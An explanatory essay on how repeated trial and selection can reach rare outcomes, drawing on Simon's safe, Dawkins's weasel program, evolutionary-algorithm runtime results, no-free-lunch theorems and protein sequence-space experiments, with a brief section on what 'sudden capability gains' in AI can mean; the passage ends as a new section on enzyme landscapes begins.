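# Can repeated trial and selection find very rare outcomes? Search-space structure, selection pressure and sudden gains in AI

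## How repeated trials and selection change the odds

Search by trial and selection is any process that makes candidates, tests them and keeps the better ones. In biological evolution, organisms reproduce with small heritable differences, and some leave more offspring than others. Engineers use the same method in evolutionary algorithms to develop designs or computer programs. AI training is similar, though a calculation often picks the direction of the next change. All of these processes have produced things that one random attempt almost never would, such as the eye in the case of evolution. The question is when repetition and selection together can reach an outcome that rare, and when they would run for longer than the age of the universe and find nothing.

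A baker trying to improve a loaf can illustrate the basic terms. The *search space* is the set of all candidates a search could consider, together with which candidates it can reach from which in one step. For the baker it holds every combination of flour, water, salt, yeast and oven time, and two recipes are neighbours if a single change turns one into the other. *Variation* is the step that makes new candidates, from old ones or from scratch: the baker adds some salt, or joins one recipe's dough to another's baking time. *Fitness* is the score that decides which candidates stay, here the marks that the family gives each loaf. (In biology it means expected reproductive success.)

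A *fitness landscape* is the search space with a fitness value for every candidate. It is usually pictured as a hiking map, where each recipe has a location and the family's score for it is the altitude. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) instead write the landscape as a list of numbers, one for each possible type of organism at a given place and time. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's chance of survival or copying. It is high if the baker makes twenty loaves and keeps only the best recipe, and low if she throws out only the worst.

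### Independent trials

In *single-step selection* a search draws independent candidates and keeps the best, and nothing carries over between draws. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the average wait for the first success is 1/p tries. Take p to be one in a million. A thousand tries then succeed about 0.1% of the time, a million tries about 63%, and three million about 95%. The wait also has no memory. A search that has already failed ten million times still has, on average, another million tries to go, and its record of failures holds no sign of whether success is near.

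Repeated trials can find a one-in-a-million event if each try takes little time and effort. But p, the chance of success on each try, shrinks fast as the target gets more complicated. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) calculates this for strings from a 26-letter alphabet, where finding a given string of L letters takes 26^L tries on average. A billion tries are enough for about six letters, and a billion searchers making a billion tries each can find about twelve. The length of string that blind trial can find grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries. Arthur uses this to argue against the idea that a planet with a self-regulating biosphere was bound to arise by luck because the galaxy has some 10^12 stars.

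### A safe with and without clicks

The social scientist Herbert Simon, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), described a safe whose lock has ten dials, each with a hundred settings, which gives 100^10, or 10^20, possible codes. A burglar who never repeats a code will try half of them on average before the safe opens. At one try per second, those 5 × 10^19 tries would take about 1.6 trillion years. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials separately, in about fifty tries each. The door then opens after about 500 tries, or a little over eight minutes.

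The same arithmetic covers safes that are less defective than Simon's:

| What produces a click | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each correct dial | 500 |
| Each correct pair of dials | 25,000 |
| Each correct group of five dials | 10 billion |
| Only the full code | 5 × 10^19 |

Every row has the same 10^20 codes, only one of which opens the door, but the rows differ in how much the burglar can learn from a wrong code. Clicks reveal partial success, so he can tell a code with three correct dials from one with none. Simon held that selectivity, in both problem solving and evolution, always amounts to feedback of information from the environment. Selection therefore cannot make up for feedback that the landscape lacks. At the silent safe, all the wrong codes score the same, so however strict the burglar is, he has no basis for keeping one over another.

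Information about partial success also helps only if the partial success lasts. Simon's other illustration has two watchmakers who assemble watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls from customers. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts and then joins them, so he loses only a little work with each call. With a one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Hora's subassemblies are *stepping stones*, intermediate candidates that survive selection and from which the target is easier to reach. Simon thought the watchmaker example gave a very conservative estimate of the savings, and that the safe example might overestimate them because it treats all arrangements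 as equally likely.

*Cumulative selection* is selection in rounds, where each round varies what the last round kept. Arthur derives waiting times for it that apply to the safe if the burglar spins dials at random and leaves the correct ones alone. If the dials can lock only in a fixed order, the wait is about 1,000 spins. If he can spin all the unsolved dials at once and any of them may lock, it is about 290. Simon's figure of 500 lies in between because his burglar goes through each dial's settings without repeating any. How these waits grow matters more than the particular figures. The fixed-order wait grows in proportion to the number of dials, and the free-order wait grows only with the logarithm of that number. Each extra dial makes the silent safe a hundred times harder to open.

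Arthur lists three conditions for cumulative selection: the candidate's features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and variation is not so fast that it destroys gains before the process can build on them. The list includes neither a population nor reproduction. Repeated rounds of selection are not enough by themselves. Arthur illustrates this with the philosopher Karen Neander's example of gravel falling through a stack of ever finer sieves. The last sieve alone would have given the same result, because no new stones appear along the way.

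### Rarity in bits

Measuring rarity in bits is useful because the bits for successive steps add up. An outcome with probability p has a rarity of log2(1/p) bits, so each additional bit halves the probability. A one-in-a-million outcome has a rarity of 19.9 bits. Guessing the setting of a single dial on Simon's safe has a rarity of 6.6 bits, and guessing the full code has a rarity of 66.4 bits, ten times as much.

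Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, uses this scale for any process that steers towards preferred outcomes. He measures the probability of getting, at random, an outcome at least as good as the one achieved, so the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth two bits. The result depends on what "at random" means. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what a million random tries would be, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* assumes a default distribution from the start. For a search, the natural default is its *proposal distribution*, the probabilities with which it generates each possible candidate before selection. Someone hitting three letter keys at random types "the" once in 17,576 attempts on average, which is about 14 bits, while someone typing English words types it about once in twenty words, or roughly 4 bits. An outcome's rarity therefore depends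 on how candidates are generated, and a better source of candidates can save more tries than any amount of selection.

### How much selection one round can supply

*Best-of-N* means generating N candidates and keeping the highest-scoring one. It can only keep an outcome that appears among the N candidates. If an outcome has probability p in a single draw, the chance that it appears at least once is at most N times p. Best-of-N can therefore multiply the probability of an outcome by at most N, a gain of log2 N bits. A billion tries provide at most 30 bits. The silent safe requires 66, so the chance of opening it in a billion tries is only about one in a hundred billion.

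Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied the average version of this limit for language models, where a program draws N answers and keeps the one that a reward function ranks highest. They measured how much the kept answers differ from the model's ordinary ones using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Earlier papers had given this divergence as exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N in natural units, but Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. For a thousand draws, the bound is about 8.5 bits, a little under the simple ceiling of 10. The true figure can be far lower. If a model has just two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, selection can contribute at most one bit however many answers are drawn, because always picking the good answer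 only doubles its probability.

If intermediates have different scores and each round starts from what the last one kept, each round can multiply the odds again, so R rounds of N candidates have a ceiling of R × log2 N bits. A hundred rounds of a thousand candidates could in principle supply nearly 1,000 bits. On a *plateau*, a region where neighbouring candidates all score the same, the search keeps a candidate at random, and the next round starts no closer to the target on average. The hundred rounds then amount to 100,000 separate tries, with a ceiling of log2(100,000), or under 17 bits.

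Some landscapes are harder to search than a flat one. A *fitness valley* is a set of worse candidates that a search must cross to reach a better one. On a *deceptive landscape*, following higher scores leads away from the target. Strong selection does harm there because it keeps the search near candidates with misleadingly high scores.

Biologists have argued for decades about how much information selection can add per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents who have sixteen children, only two of whom reproduce. Selection has then cut the possibilities by a factor of eight, which is three bits. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, Worden (2022) defends a limit of the same form, which he first published in 1995. His limit is about log2(N/2) bits per generation for N offspring per pair, and it covers all the traits of a species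 together. The physicist David MacKay reached a much higher figure. In his model of a sexually reproducing population, a genome of G bits could gain on the order of √G bits per generation, which for humans would be around ten thousand.

MacKay and Worden disagree largely about the fitness landscape. MacKay assumed that each site in the genome adds its own small amount to fitness, whatever the other sites hold. Worden calls this absurd, and his objection is reasonable for many genes. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell fails if any one of its enzymes fails, so the enzymes' contributions multiply rather than add. But Worden's own limit looks too strict as a general law. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a bound for whole populations that grows with population size times the variation in fitness. Each parent is picked separately,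 so the limit on a single pick does not limit the total. They trace the older, tighter limits to models without chance effects, which correspond to the extreme case of very strong selection. In their single-gene example, weak selection could gain up to N bits per unit of fitness variation in a population of N, while the strongest possible selection could gain only one bit per unit. They also note that breeders who select too hard lose long-term progress because they use up the diversity that later rounds need.

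*Epistasis*, the dependence of one change's effect on which other changes are present, shows most clearly how much the landscape matters. Peck and Waxman compare the two extremes in a standard model where a population starts from a random genome and takes one beneficial mutation at a time. With no epistasis, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three-quarters of its sites. When every site affects every other, it stops after roughly ln(3L − 1) beneficial changes, where L is the number of sites, or about 17 changes for a bacterium with five million sites. The population is then on a *local optimum*, a candidate whose neighbours all score lower, and nearly all of its genome is still the random sequence it started with.

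### Three meanings of a sudden gain

A *sudden capability gain* is an increase in an AI system's abilities that is large and fast compared with the previous trend. People use the phrase for at least three kinds of event, and each requires different evidence.

A single system may stay on a plateau and then improve abruptly. The purest example is a safe that gives no feedback on wrong codes. The billionth wrong code is no better than the first, so partial credit would show no progress before the right code opens the door.

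A test score may also jump while the ability behind it grows steadily. A burglar at the clicking safe solves a dial about every fifty tries, but an observer who watches only the door records failure until the last dial is set. Any test that requires several correct steps in a row hides some progress in the same way. A system that gets each of ten independent steps right half the time passes about 0.1% of the tests. At 80% per step it passes 11%, and at 95% it passes 60%. Scoring each step separately would remove most of the jump.

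Finally, the rate of progress may rise. A burglar who opens one safe a month might spend the proceeds on better tools, and soon open one a week and later one a day. This can happen even if no single safe opens abruptly. The acceleration would be visible only in the dates of the openings, and it would take a fairly long run of them to tell a lasting change of pace from a lucky month.

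## Strings of letters and artificial landscapes

### Dawkins's program

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a computer program for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), his book on natural selection, to show the difference between single-step and cumulative selection. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, which has 28 characters including spaces. Dawkins imagined a monkey at a keyboard with 27 keys, the capital letters and a space bar. The monkey can type 27^28 different 28-character strings, or about 1.2 × 10^40, so the line has a rarity of 133 bits. A computer generating ten million random strings a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in three million billion of producing it.

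Dawkins's program starts from a random string of 28 characters. It copies the string repeatedly, with a small chance of a random error in each character, and compares every copy with the target. It then keeps only the closest match and copies it to make the next generation. In the first run that Dawkins printed, the string had 3 correct characters in generation 1, 11 in generation 10, 20 in generation 20, 24 in generation 30 and 27 in generation 40. It reached the target in generation 43, and two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. Progress slowed near the end because when only one character is wrong, an error can help in that one place but can do harm in the other 27.

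The first version of the program took about half an hour, and a version in a faster programming language took 11 seconds. Dawkins estimated that the same computer would need about 10^30 years to find the line by single-step selection. He did not publish the number of copies per generation or the error rate, so nobody can convert his generations into tries. A simpler version of the program makes one copy at a time, changes one character per copy on average and keeps the copy unless it is worse. It needs at most about 7,600 copies on average to find the line.

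The score measures the distance to a phrase that the programmer already has. Dawkins himself called the model misleading in this respect, because evolution has no distant target and natural selection depends only on survival and reproduction in the present. Some critics of evolution go further and hold that the programmer has put the answer into the program.

They are right that the score came from the programmer. The program shows how fast cumulative selection works on a landscape where every correct character earns a point, but it cannot show that an eye or an enzyme evolved on such a landscape. The comparison with blind typing is still fair, because someone must also check the monkey's strings against the phrase to know when it has succeeded. The two searches have the same target and differ only in whether partly correct strings get credit, as partly correct combinations do from the clicks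 of Simon's safe. The copying step does not use the phrase, so with a different phrase in the scoring step, the same program would find any of the other 10^40 strings about as quickly.

In a later book, *Climbing Mount Improbable*, Dawkins described programs that evolve spider webs and score each web by how many flies it catches. The programs work without anyone specifying the best web in advance, but they still need a landscape on which a slightly better web catches slightly more flies.

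### Keeping every correct letter

In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) used a simpler, exactly solvable model to answer the claim that evolution has not had enough time. The claim assumes that all the improvements a species needs have to turn up in the same round. If the species has to improve L genes, and one variant in K of each gene is an improvement, the average wait is then K^L rounds. Wilf and Ewens objected that a population keeps a better gene for the eye even if the gene for the liver has yet to improve.

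In their model, a player tries to find an unknown word of L letters from an alphabet of K. The player guesses every letter, keeps the correct ones and guesses the others again, like the burglar who spins all his unsolved dials at once. A given letter is still wrong after r rounds with probability (1 − 1/K)^r. The chance that all L letters are correct by then is

(1 − (1 − 1/K)^r)^L

The word is complete when its slowest letter is, so the average wait for the word is the average of the longest of L independent waits. Wilf and Ewens show that this is very nearly

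(ln L + γ) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For a large alphabet, ln(K/(K − 1)) is close to 1/K, and the wait is therefore about K log L rounds.

For Dawkins's phrase, with K = 27 and L = 28, the formula gives about 104 rounds. A single letter takes 27 rounds on average. About ten of the 28 letters are still wrong after 27 rounds, about four after 54, and about one after 81. The player spends the remaining rounds on the letters that are still wrong. A phrase twice as long would take only about 18 more rounds.

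Wilf and Ewens also tried numbers closer to biology. They took 20,000 genes and a population with a million births a year, which would produce about 250 new mutations per gene each year. If one mutation in 10,000 is favourable, a given gene gets a favourable one about every 40 years, so K is 40. The leading term of their formula then gives about 390 rounds, and the fuller version above gives about 414. They wrote that blind search would take 10^34,040 rounds. The correct figure, 40^20,000, is nearer to 10^32,041, but the error does not affect their argument.

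The rounds measure only the wait for favourable mutations to appear. They leave out the generations that each mutation needs to spread, so the result doesn't mean that evolution could rebuild a genome in four centuries. Many favourable mutations also die out by chance while they are rare. Wilf and Ewens mention this, and so does the biologist Jerry Coyne in *There’s plenty of time for evolution* (2010), a post about their paper on the blog Why Evolution Is True. By a standard estimate in population genetics, a new mutation with a 1% advantage escapes early loss only about 2% of the time. That would raise K from 40 to 2,000 and multiply the wait by about fifty, to about 21,000 rounds, which is still far less than K^L.

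Some readers of Coyne's post objected that the model locks correct letters in place. One compared it to the game show *Wheel of Fortune* and noted that real genes keep mutating. Another pointed out that Dawkins's program has no such lock and estimated its wait at around K × L × log L, which is in line with the 7,600 copies above. The objection matters little if mutation is slow, as Arthur's conditions for cumulative selection already require. Selection then discards most copies that have lost a correct letter, so these losses slow the search but do not stop it.

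The result depends much more on the assumption that the letters are independent. Each guess is right or wrong regardless of the other letters, so the landscape has no epistasis and no valleys. If the player learned only which whole words were correct, METHINKS alone would take 27^8 rounds on average, or about 280 billion. K log L is how many rounds selection takes on a very easy landscape, and Wilf and Ewens offer no evidence that genomes resemble it. Their model still answers the argument about time, because that argument assumed the opposite extreme, also without evidence.

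### One algorithm on four landscapes

Computer scientists can isolate the effect of the landscape by keeping the algorithm fixed and proving how long it takes on different artificial problems. They often use the *(1+1) EA*, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one offspring. It starts from a random string of n bits (0s and 1s). At every step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. One bit flips on average, with no flips in about 37% of copies and exactly one in another 37%. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (Lehre, 2026) formally defines the running time as the number of strings the algorithm tests before it first tests the best one.

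The four landscapes below share the same 2^n strings and the same neighbours, and each has a single best string. Only the scores differ.

- **OneMax:** the score is the number of ones, so the best string is all ones. This is Dawkins's problem with a two-letter alphabet.
- **Jump:** the score rises with the number of ones up to n − k. Strings with more ones than that score below all the others, except for the string of all ones, which scores highest.
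- **Needle:** one string scores 1 and every other string scores 0.
- **Trap:** the score rises with the number of ones, as in OneMax, but the string of all zeros scores highest.

Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, brings together the proven running times for all four. With strings of 100 bits they come to roughly the following:

| Landscape | Order of the running time | Copies for n = 100 | Time at a million copies a second |
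|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | n log n | 1,250 | about a millisecond |
| Jump, k = 5 | n^k | 2.6 × 10^10 | 7 hours |
| Needle | 2^n | 2 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^16 years |
| Trap | n^n | 10^200 | 3 × 10^186 years |

On OneMax, a string with i zeros left has i single flips that improve it. A copy makes one of these flips and no other change with probability at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. For n = 100, improvements come quickly at first, and the last zero takes about 270 copies. These waits add up to roughly en ln n, or 1,250 copies. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) gives an upper limit of en(1 + ln(n/2)), which is about 1,335. Doerr notes that copies with more than one flip make almost no difference to the running time here. Large mutations mainly help in leaving a local optimum.

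Jump has such an optimum. With k = 5, the algorithm climbs to 95 ones about as fast as on OneMax, but then discards every copy with 96 to 99 ones because those strings score worse. To cross the valley, one copy must flip all five remaining zeros and none of the 95 ones, which happens about once in 26 billion copies. Each extra bit multiplies the wait by about a hundred, so widening the valley to ten bits would increase the wait from the seven hours in the table to nearly eight million years.

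A larger population does not solve the problem. According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), standard algorithms that rely on mutation alone need at least order n^k tests, however many parents and offspring they use. Changing how copies vary helps more. If a copy flipped five bits on average instead of one, the wait at the edge of the valley would fall from 26 billion copies to about 420 million. Crossover, which joins parts of two parents, can reduce the order of the running time from n^k to n^(k−1). For strings of 100 bits, that means on the order of a hundred times fewer tests.

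Weaker selection works better on shallow valleys than on deep ones, because in a shallow valley the search can accept the loss and still follow the slope. The Metropolis algorithm, which Doerr also analyses, flips one bit at a time and accepts a loss of d points with probability e^(−d/T), so a higher temperature T means weaker selection. In the usual version of Jump, the first step into the five-bit valley lowers the score by 96 points. To accept that step even 1% of the time, the algorithm needs a temperature of about 21. At that temperature it also accepts 95% of one-point losses, so it stays around 51 ones and almost never gets near the valley.

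Needle is one large plateau, so the (1+1) EA wanders at random until it finds the target. It takes about 58% longer than blind guessing, because more than a third of its copies are identical to their parents and test nothing new. A search that never repeated a string would need (2^n + 1)/2 tests on average, which *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* reports as the minimum for any algorithm that uses only the scores. Neural networks have similar difficulty learning parity, because getting some of the relevant bits right barely reduces the error.

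Selection makes the search much longer on Trap. The algorithm climbs to the string of all ones within about a thousand copies, and then has to flip all 100 bits in a single copy to reach the best string. The chance of that is one in 100^100. Doerr explains that an average of n^n copies, where n is the number of bits, is the worst the (1+1) EA can do on any landscape, because a copy of any string has at least one chance in n^n of being the best string. Blind guessing would take about 10^30 tries, so following the scores makes the search about 10^170 times longer.

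A different selection rule can escape this trap. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021) covers algorithms that select strings whose scores have appeared least often so far, whether those scores are good or bad. Such an algorithm behaves identically on OneMax, Jump and Trap, because the three differ only in the score given to each number of ones, and it solves all of them efficiently. This works only because strings with the same number of ones share a score, and those groups lead step by step to the best string. If the best string of a trap could be anywhere, regardless of the slope, every algorithm would again have to try about half of all strings on average.

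A landscape can be slow to search even when it has no valleys. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of the (1 + 1) Evolutionary Algorithm*, proved that the algorithm needs exponential time on a certain landscape with a single peak. Every string below the peak has a better neighbour, but a path of small improvements can pass through an enormous number of strings before reaching the peak. They proved the same for a landscape where bits interact only in pairs, so even simple epistasis can make the search this slow. Several other researchers had not expected either result.

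### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready's *no-free-lunch theorem*, from the 1990s, rules out an algorithm that is better than the rest on average over all possible landscapes. Take a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of scores. A landscape is any function f from X to Y. A search algorithm tests one candidate at a time, chooses the next on the basis of the results so far, and never tests the same candidate twice. Then for any two algorithms a and b, any number of tests m and any sequence d of m scores,

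Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum includes every function from X to Y exactly once. If all these functions are equally likely, then both algorithms have the same chance of producing any given sequence of scores. Any measure of performance that depends only on the scores therefore has the same average for both. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) names the two basic assumptions as finite sets and a uniform average over all functions. The rule about repeats matters as well, since the (1+1) EA wastes many of its tests on strings it has already tried.

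An example with two candidates, A and B, shows why the theorem holds. Each can score 0 or 1, which makes four possible landscapes. Whatever A scores, B scores 0 in one of the two matching landscapes and 1 in the other, so A's score carries no information about B's. The same is true with more candidates, so the scores a hill-climber has already seen don't help it choose where to look next. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that an algorithm deliberately seeking bad scores therefore does as well, averaged over all landscapes, as one seeking good scores.

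This result implies that evolution and machine learning do no better than chance only if the landscapes they meet are a uniform sample of all possible functions, a condition people sometimes overlook. Nearly all possible functions are noise, with no relation between the scores of neighbours. For strings of 100 bits and 101 possible scores, there are 101^(2^100) functions. Only 2^100 of these are versions of OneMax, one for each possible target string, and the (1+1) EA solves every one of them in about 1,250 copies. It must do correspondingly worse on other functions, such as Trap, but that does not matter to someone who only ever meets OneMax.

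Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the theorem. For a set of equally likely landscapes, all algorithms have the same average performance if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that any shuffle of the scores among the candidates produces another landscape in the set. The set of all Needle landscapes is closed under permutation because shuffling the scores only moves the needle, so no algorithm can beat the average of (2^n + 1)/2 there. The set of all OneMax landscapes is not closed, because most shuffles destroy the slope.

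Closed sets are a negligible share of all possible sets of landscapes. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a closed set. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) finds the theorem a poor guide to restricted classes of problems. The word "violations" in its title is too strong, since the theorem covers only closed sets.

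Wolpert uses the uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool and doesn't think the theorem is a reason to assume it. He concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it is used on. For example, machine learning researchers often choose between methods by testing them on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method with the worst test result would work equally well. Nobody does this, and Wolpert infers that scientists share an assumption about which problems occur, although it is hard to write down. Lehre's paper gives an example of better alignment in search. A language model designed an algorithm with a running time of order n^2 for an artificial problem on which the (1+1) EA needs exponential time, and a computer checked the proof.

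Wolpert cautions against dismissing the theorem just because real problems are not uniformly distributed. That fact alone does not favour any particular algorithm, because the real distribution could suit a different one. Defending evolution's search power therefore requires evidence that mutations often turn working candidates into better ones. Biologists can measure how often this happens in proteins.

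## Functional proteins and RNA in sequence space

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines what the protein does. Cells use 20 kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 has 20^100, or about 10^130, possible sequences. In 1969 the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury argued that numbers this large are incompatible with natural selection. He reasoned that far fewer proteins could ever have existed on Earth, so mutation had almost no chance of producing one that works, and selection would have nothing to act on.

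Maynard Smith (1970), in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, answered him with a word game. The player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, and each step must produce a meaningful word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. The words represent proteins and the letters represent amino acids. The requirement that each word be meaningful represents selection, which usually removes a useless protein before a second mutation can repair it.

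Maynard Smith imagined all possible sequences arranged in a *protein space*, where two sequences are neighbours if a single substitution turns one into the other. He argued that functional proteins must form a continuous network in this space, so that a population can move through the network one mutation at a time without passing through a nonfunctional one.

His condition for such a network is fN > 1. N is the number of proteins that one mutation can make from a working protein, and f is the fraction of these neighbours that are at least as good as the original in some environment. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 possible substitutions, 19 at each position, but because of the genetic code, a single mutation can produce only about 1,000 of them. So more than about one neighbour in 1,000 must be at least as good as the original. The share of working proteins among all sequences can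 be far lower, because a neighbour of a working protein is much more likely to work than a random sequence.

Maynard Smith (1962), in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution*, had already allowed for working proteins outside the network. An editor's note to that essay gives their share p as the solution of

p = e^((p − 1)fN)

With fN = 2, about 20% of working proteins are out of reach, and with fN = 5 fewer than 1% are. The formula assumes that working sequences are scattered independently. If they are clustered, an average of more than one working neighbour does not guarantee a large network. Maynard Smith's example of an island, the words ALLY, ABLY, ABLE and AXLE, has an average of 1.5 neighbours per word, yet none of the four connects to any word outside the group. He thought that isolated proteins probably existed, and that people might one day synthesise them so that farm animals could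 digest the nylon and polythene covering England.

### Six trillion random proteins

The first proteins had no working neighbours to evolve from, and Maynard Smith treated their origin as a separate problem. Their origin depends on how often a random sequence does anything useful. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each with 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells.

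Keefe and Szostak attached each protein to its own messenger RNA, which holds the instructions for making it. In each round they passed the proteins over a column with ATP fixed to it, collected those that bound, copied their RNA and made new proteins from the copies. Over eight rounds, the fraction that bound rose from 0.1% to 6.2%. They identified four new ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to one another or to any in the databases of biological proteins.

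They estimated that about one random sequence in 10^11 binds ATP. Finding four binders among 6 × 10^12 sequences would alone give a lower frequency, about one in 1.5 × 10^12. The published estimate implies that the library held some 60 binders and that the procedure lost most of them. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, adds that the proteins from these eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to help them bind, so proteins that bind ATP without it may be rarer. She also reports the estimate as the frequency of any given biological activity, which goes well beyond the experiment because it tested only for ATP binding.

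The eight rounds resemble Neander's stack of sieves more than cumulative selection, because copying made the binders more numerous but added few new sequences. The rounds had to be repeated because one pass over the column also let through many proteins that did not bind. If one in 10^11 proteins bound at the start, each round increased the binders' share about seventeenfold on average.

Cumulative selection began when Keefe and Szostak introduced mutations and continued selecting. According to Brem, 34% of the library then bound ATP. She reports that eight proteins from the final generation shared about 80% of their sequence, so they differed from one another at around 16 of 80 positions. This suggests that many working sequences lie close together, as Maynard Smith's network requires. The evolved proteins still fell short of natural ones in some ways. *Structural Insights into the Evolution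 of a Non-Biological Protein* reports that the tightest binder needed high concentrations of free ATP to stay folded and soluble.

Blind sampling worked in the first stage because so many sequences bind ATP. There are about 10^104 sequences of 80 amino acids, and if one in 10^11 binds ATP, about 10^93 of them do. Finding any ATP-binding sequence requires 36.5 bits of selection, while finding one particular sequence would require 346 bits. Best-of-N with 6 × 10^12 candidates can supply up to 42 bits.

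The margin disappears quickly for rarer functions. Suppose a protein must have two independent features, each as rare as ATP binding. One sequence in 10^22 would have both, and a library of the same size would have about one chance in 1.7 billion of containing such a sequence. Cumulative selection could find one feature first and then the other among that protein's mutants, if the first feature is useful by itself.

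RNA molecules can also fold and bind other molecules, and Keefe and Szostak judged that working sequences are about as common in comparable RNA libraries as in protein libraries. Wilson and Szostak's *In Vitro Selection of Functional Nucleic Acids* describes searches through more than 10^15 different RNA or DNA sequences. Even pools of that size raise the limit to only about 50 bits, which corresponds to finding one sequence in 10^15.

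Researchers can also change the proposal distribution instead of enlarging the library. *Selection and evolution of enzymes from a partially randomized non-catalytic scaffold* describes new enzymes that join pieces of RNA. They came from a library of partly random sequences built on the zinc finger, an existing protein structure. The researchers selected only for the finished product and did not need to know how an enzyme might make it.

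### Wandering towards a wide target

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) asked how the time needed to find a new function grows with a gene's length, L. They distinguished between polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of L, and exponential time, which multiplies with every few extra letters and soon becomes impractically long.

Chatterjee and colleagues' basic model is a flat landscape with one target. The target consists of a central DNA sequence and every sequence that differs from it in at most a fraction c of its positions. Outside the target, all sequences score the same, and the population wanders one mutation at a time. The model is like Needle, except that the target is a wide region instead of a single string. They proved that the average search time is exponential in L if c is below three-quarters, and polynomial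 otherwise.

The threshold comes from the four-letter alphabet of DNA. Suppose that d of the L letters differ from the centre. A random mutation hits a differing letter with probability d/L and corrects it one time in three, so it brings the sequence closer with probability d/(3L). It makes a correct letter wrong with probability (L − d)/L. These probabilities are equal when d is three-quarters of L. When half the letters are wrong, a mutation is three times as likely to move the sequence away from the centre as towards it.

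The switch is less dramatic for real genes than the theorem suggests. Random sequences differ from any centre in about three-quarters of their positions, so a target that wide contains about half of all sequences. For a gene of 1,000 letters and c = 0.7, which counts as exponential, the target still contains about one sequence in 5,000.

At c = 0.5, however, the target has about 10^538 members but contains only about one in 10^64 of all sequences. A wandering population would need on the order of 10^64 mutations to find it. Bacteria dividing every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years would have had fewer than 10^14 generations.

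Chatterjee and colleagues also proved that a polynomial number of independent searches, starting far from the target, does not solve the problem. This matches the limit on best-of-N. If 10^24 populations each tried 10^14 mutations, they would make 10^38 tries and have about one chance in 10^26 of reaching the target with c = 0.5. Many targets scattered at random may not help either, even if their number grows exponentially, because the number of sequences can grow faster. According to earlier results that Chatterjee and colleagues cite, recombination can speed up the search by at most a factor proportional to L.

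They proposed a *regeneration process* as a solution. Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the spare copy can then change without harming the organism. If the original gene is only k mutations from the target, each new duplicate starts another search from the same nearby point. For a gene of L letters, the chance that the first k mutations are all correct is k!/(3L)^k. When L is 1,000, that is one in 4.5 million for k = 2 and one in 4.5 billion for k = 3. A large bacterial population can make that many attempts over time, and the number needed grows only polynomially with gene length, as L^k.

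Repetition is essential because a single search that starts a few steps from the target still takes exponential time on average. Most searches drift away and then wander for a very long time. The regeneration process abandons these searches and starts new ones close to the target. It works even without selection on the spare copy, but selection has to preserve the original gene.

In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2014) accepts the mathematics but objects to the assumptions, pointing out that the model surrounds its peaks with wide flat valleys. Wilf and Ewens had used a smooth landscape and found the opposite result, a very short search. Wilke argues that only evidence from nature can settle which model applies.

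Wilke cites bacteria that evolved a new function in the laboratory and an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees. He also calls the regeneration process tautological because, in his view, it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where evolution can succeed.

Wilke is right that the theorems cannot show how long real evolution takes. But Chatterjee and colleagues also proved a similar switch for a landscape that is not flat, where the effects of mutations on fitness multiply. When they simplify a rugged landscape, one of their methods counts the slopes of any sufficiently high peak as part of the target. The practical question is then how much of sequence space those slopes cover. Wilke's charge of tautology is a little harsh, because it was not obvious that starting nearby would be useless without repetition.

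### A quarter of a million versions of one enzyme

When the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, he already worried about how much of it the slopes of high peaks cover. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) recounts his concern that selection would carry a species to the nearest peak, even though innumerable higher ones lay elsewhere.

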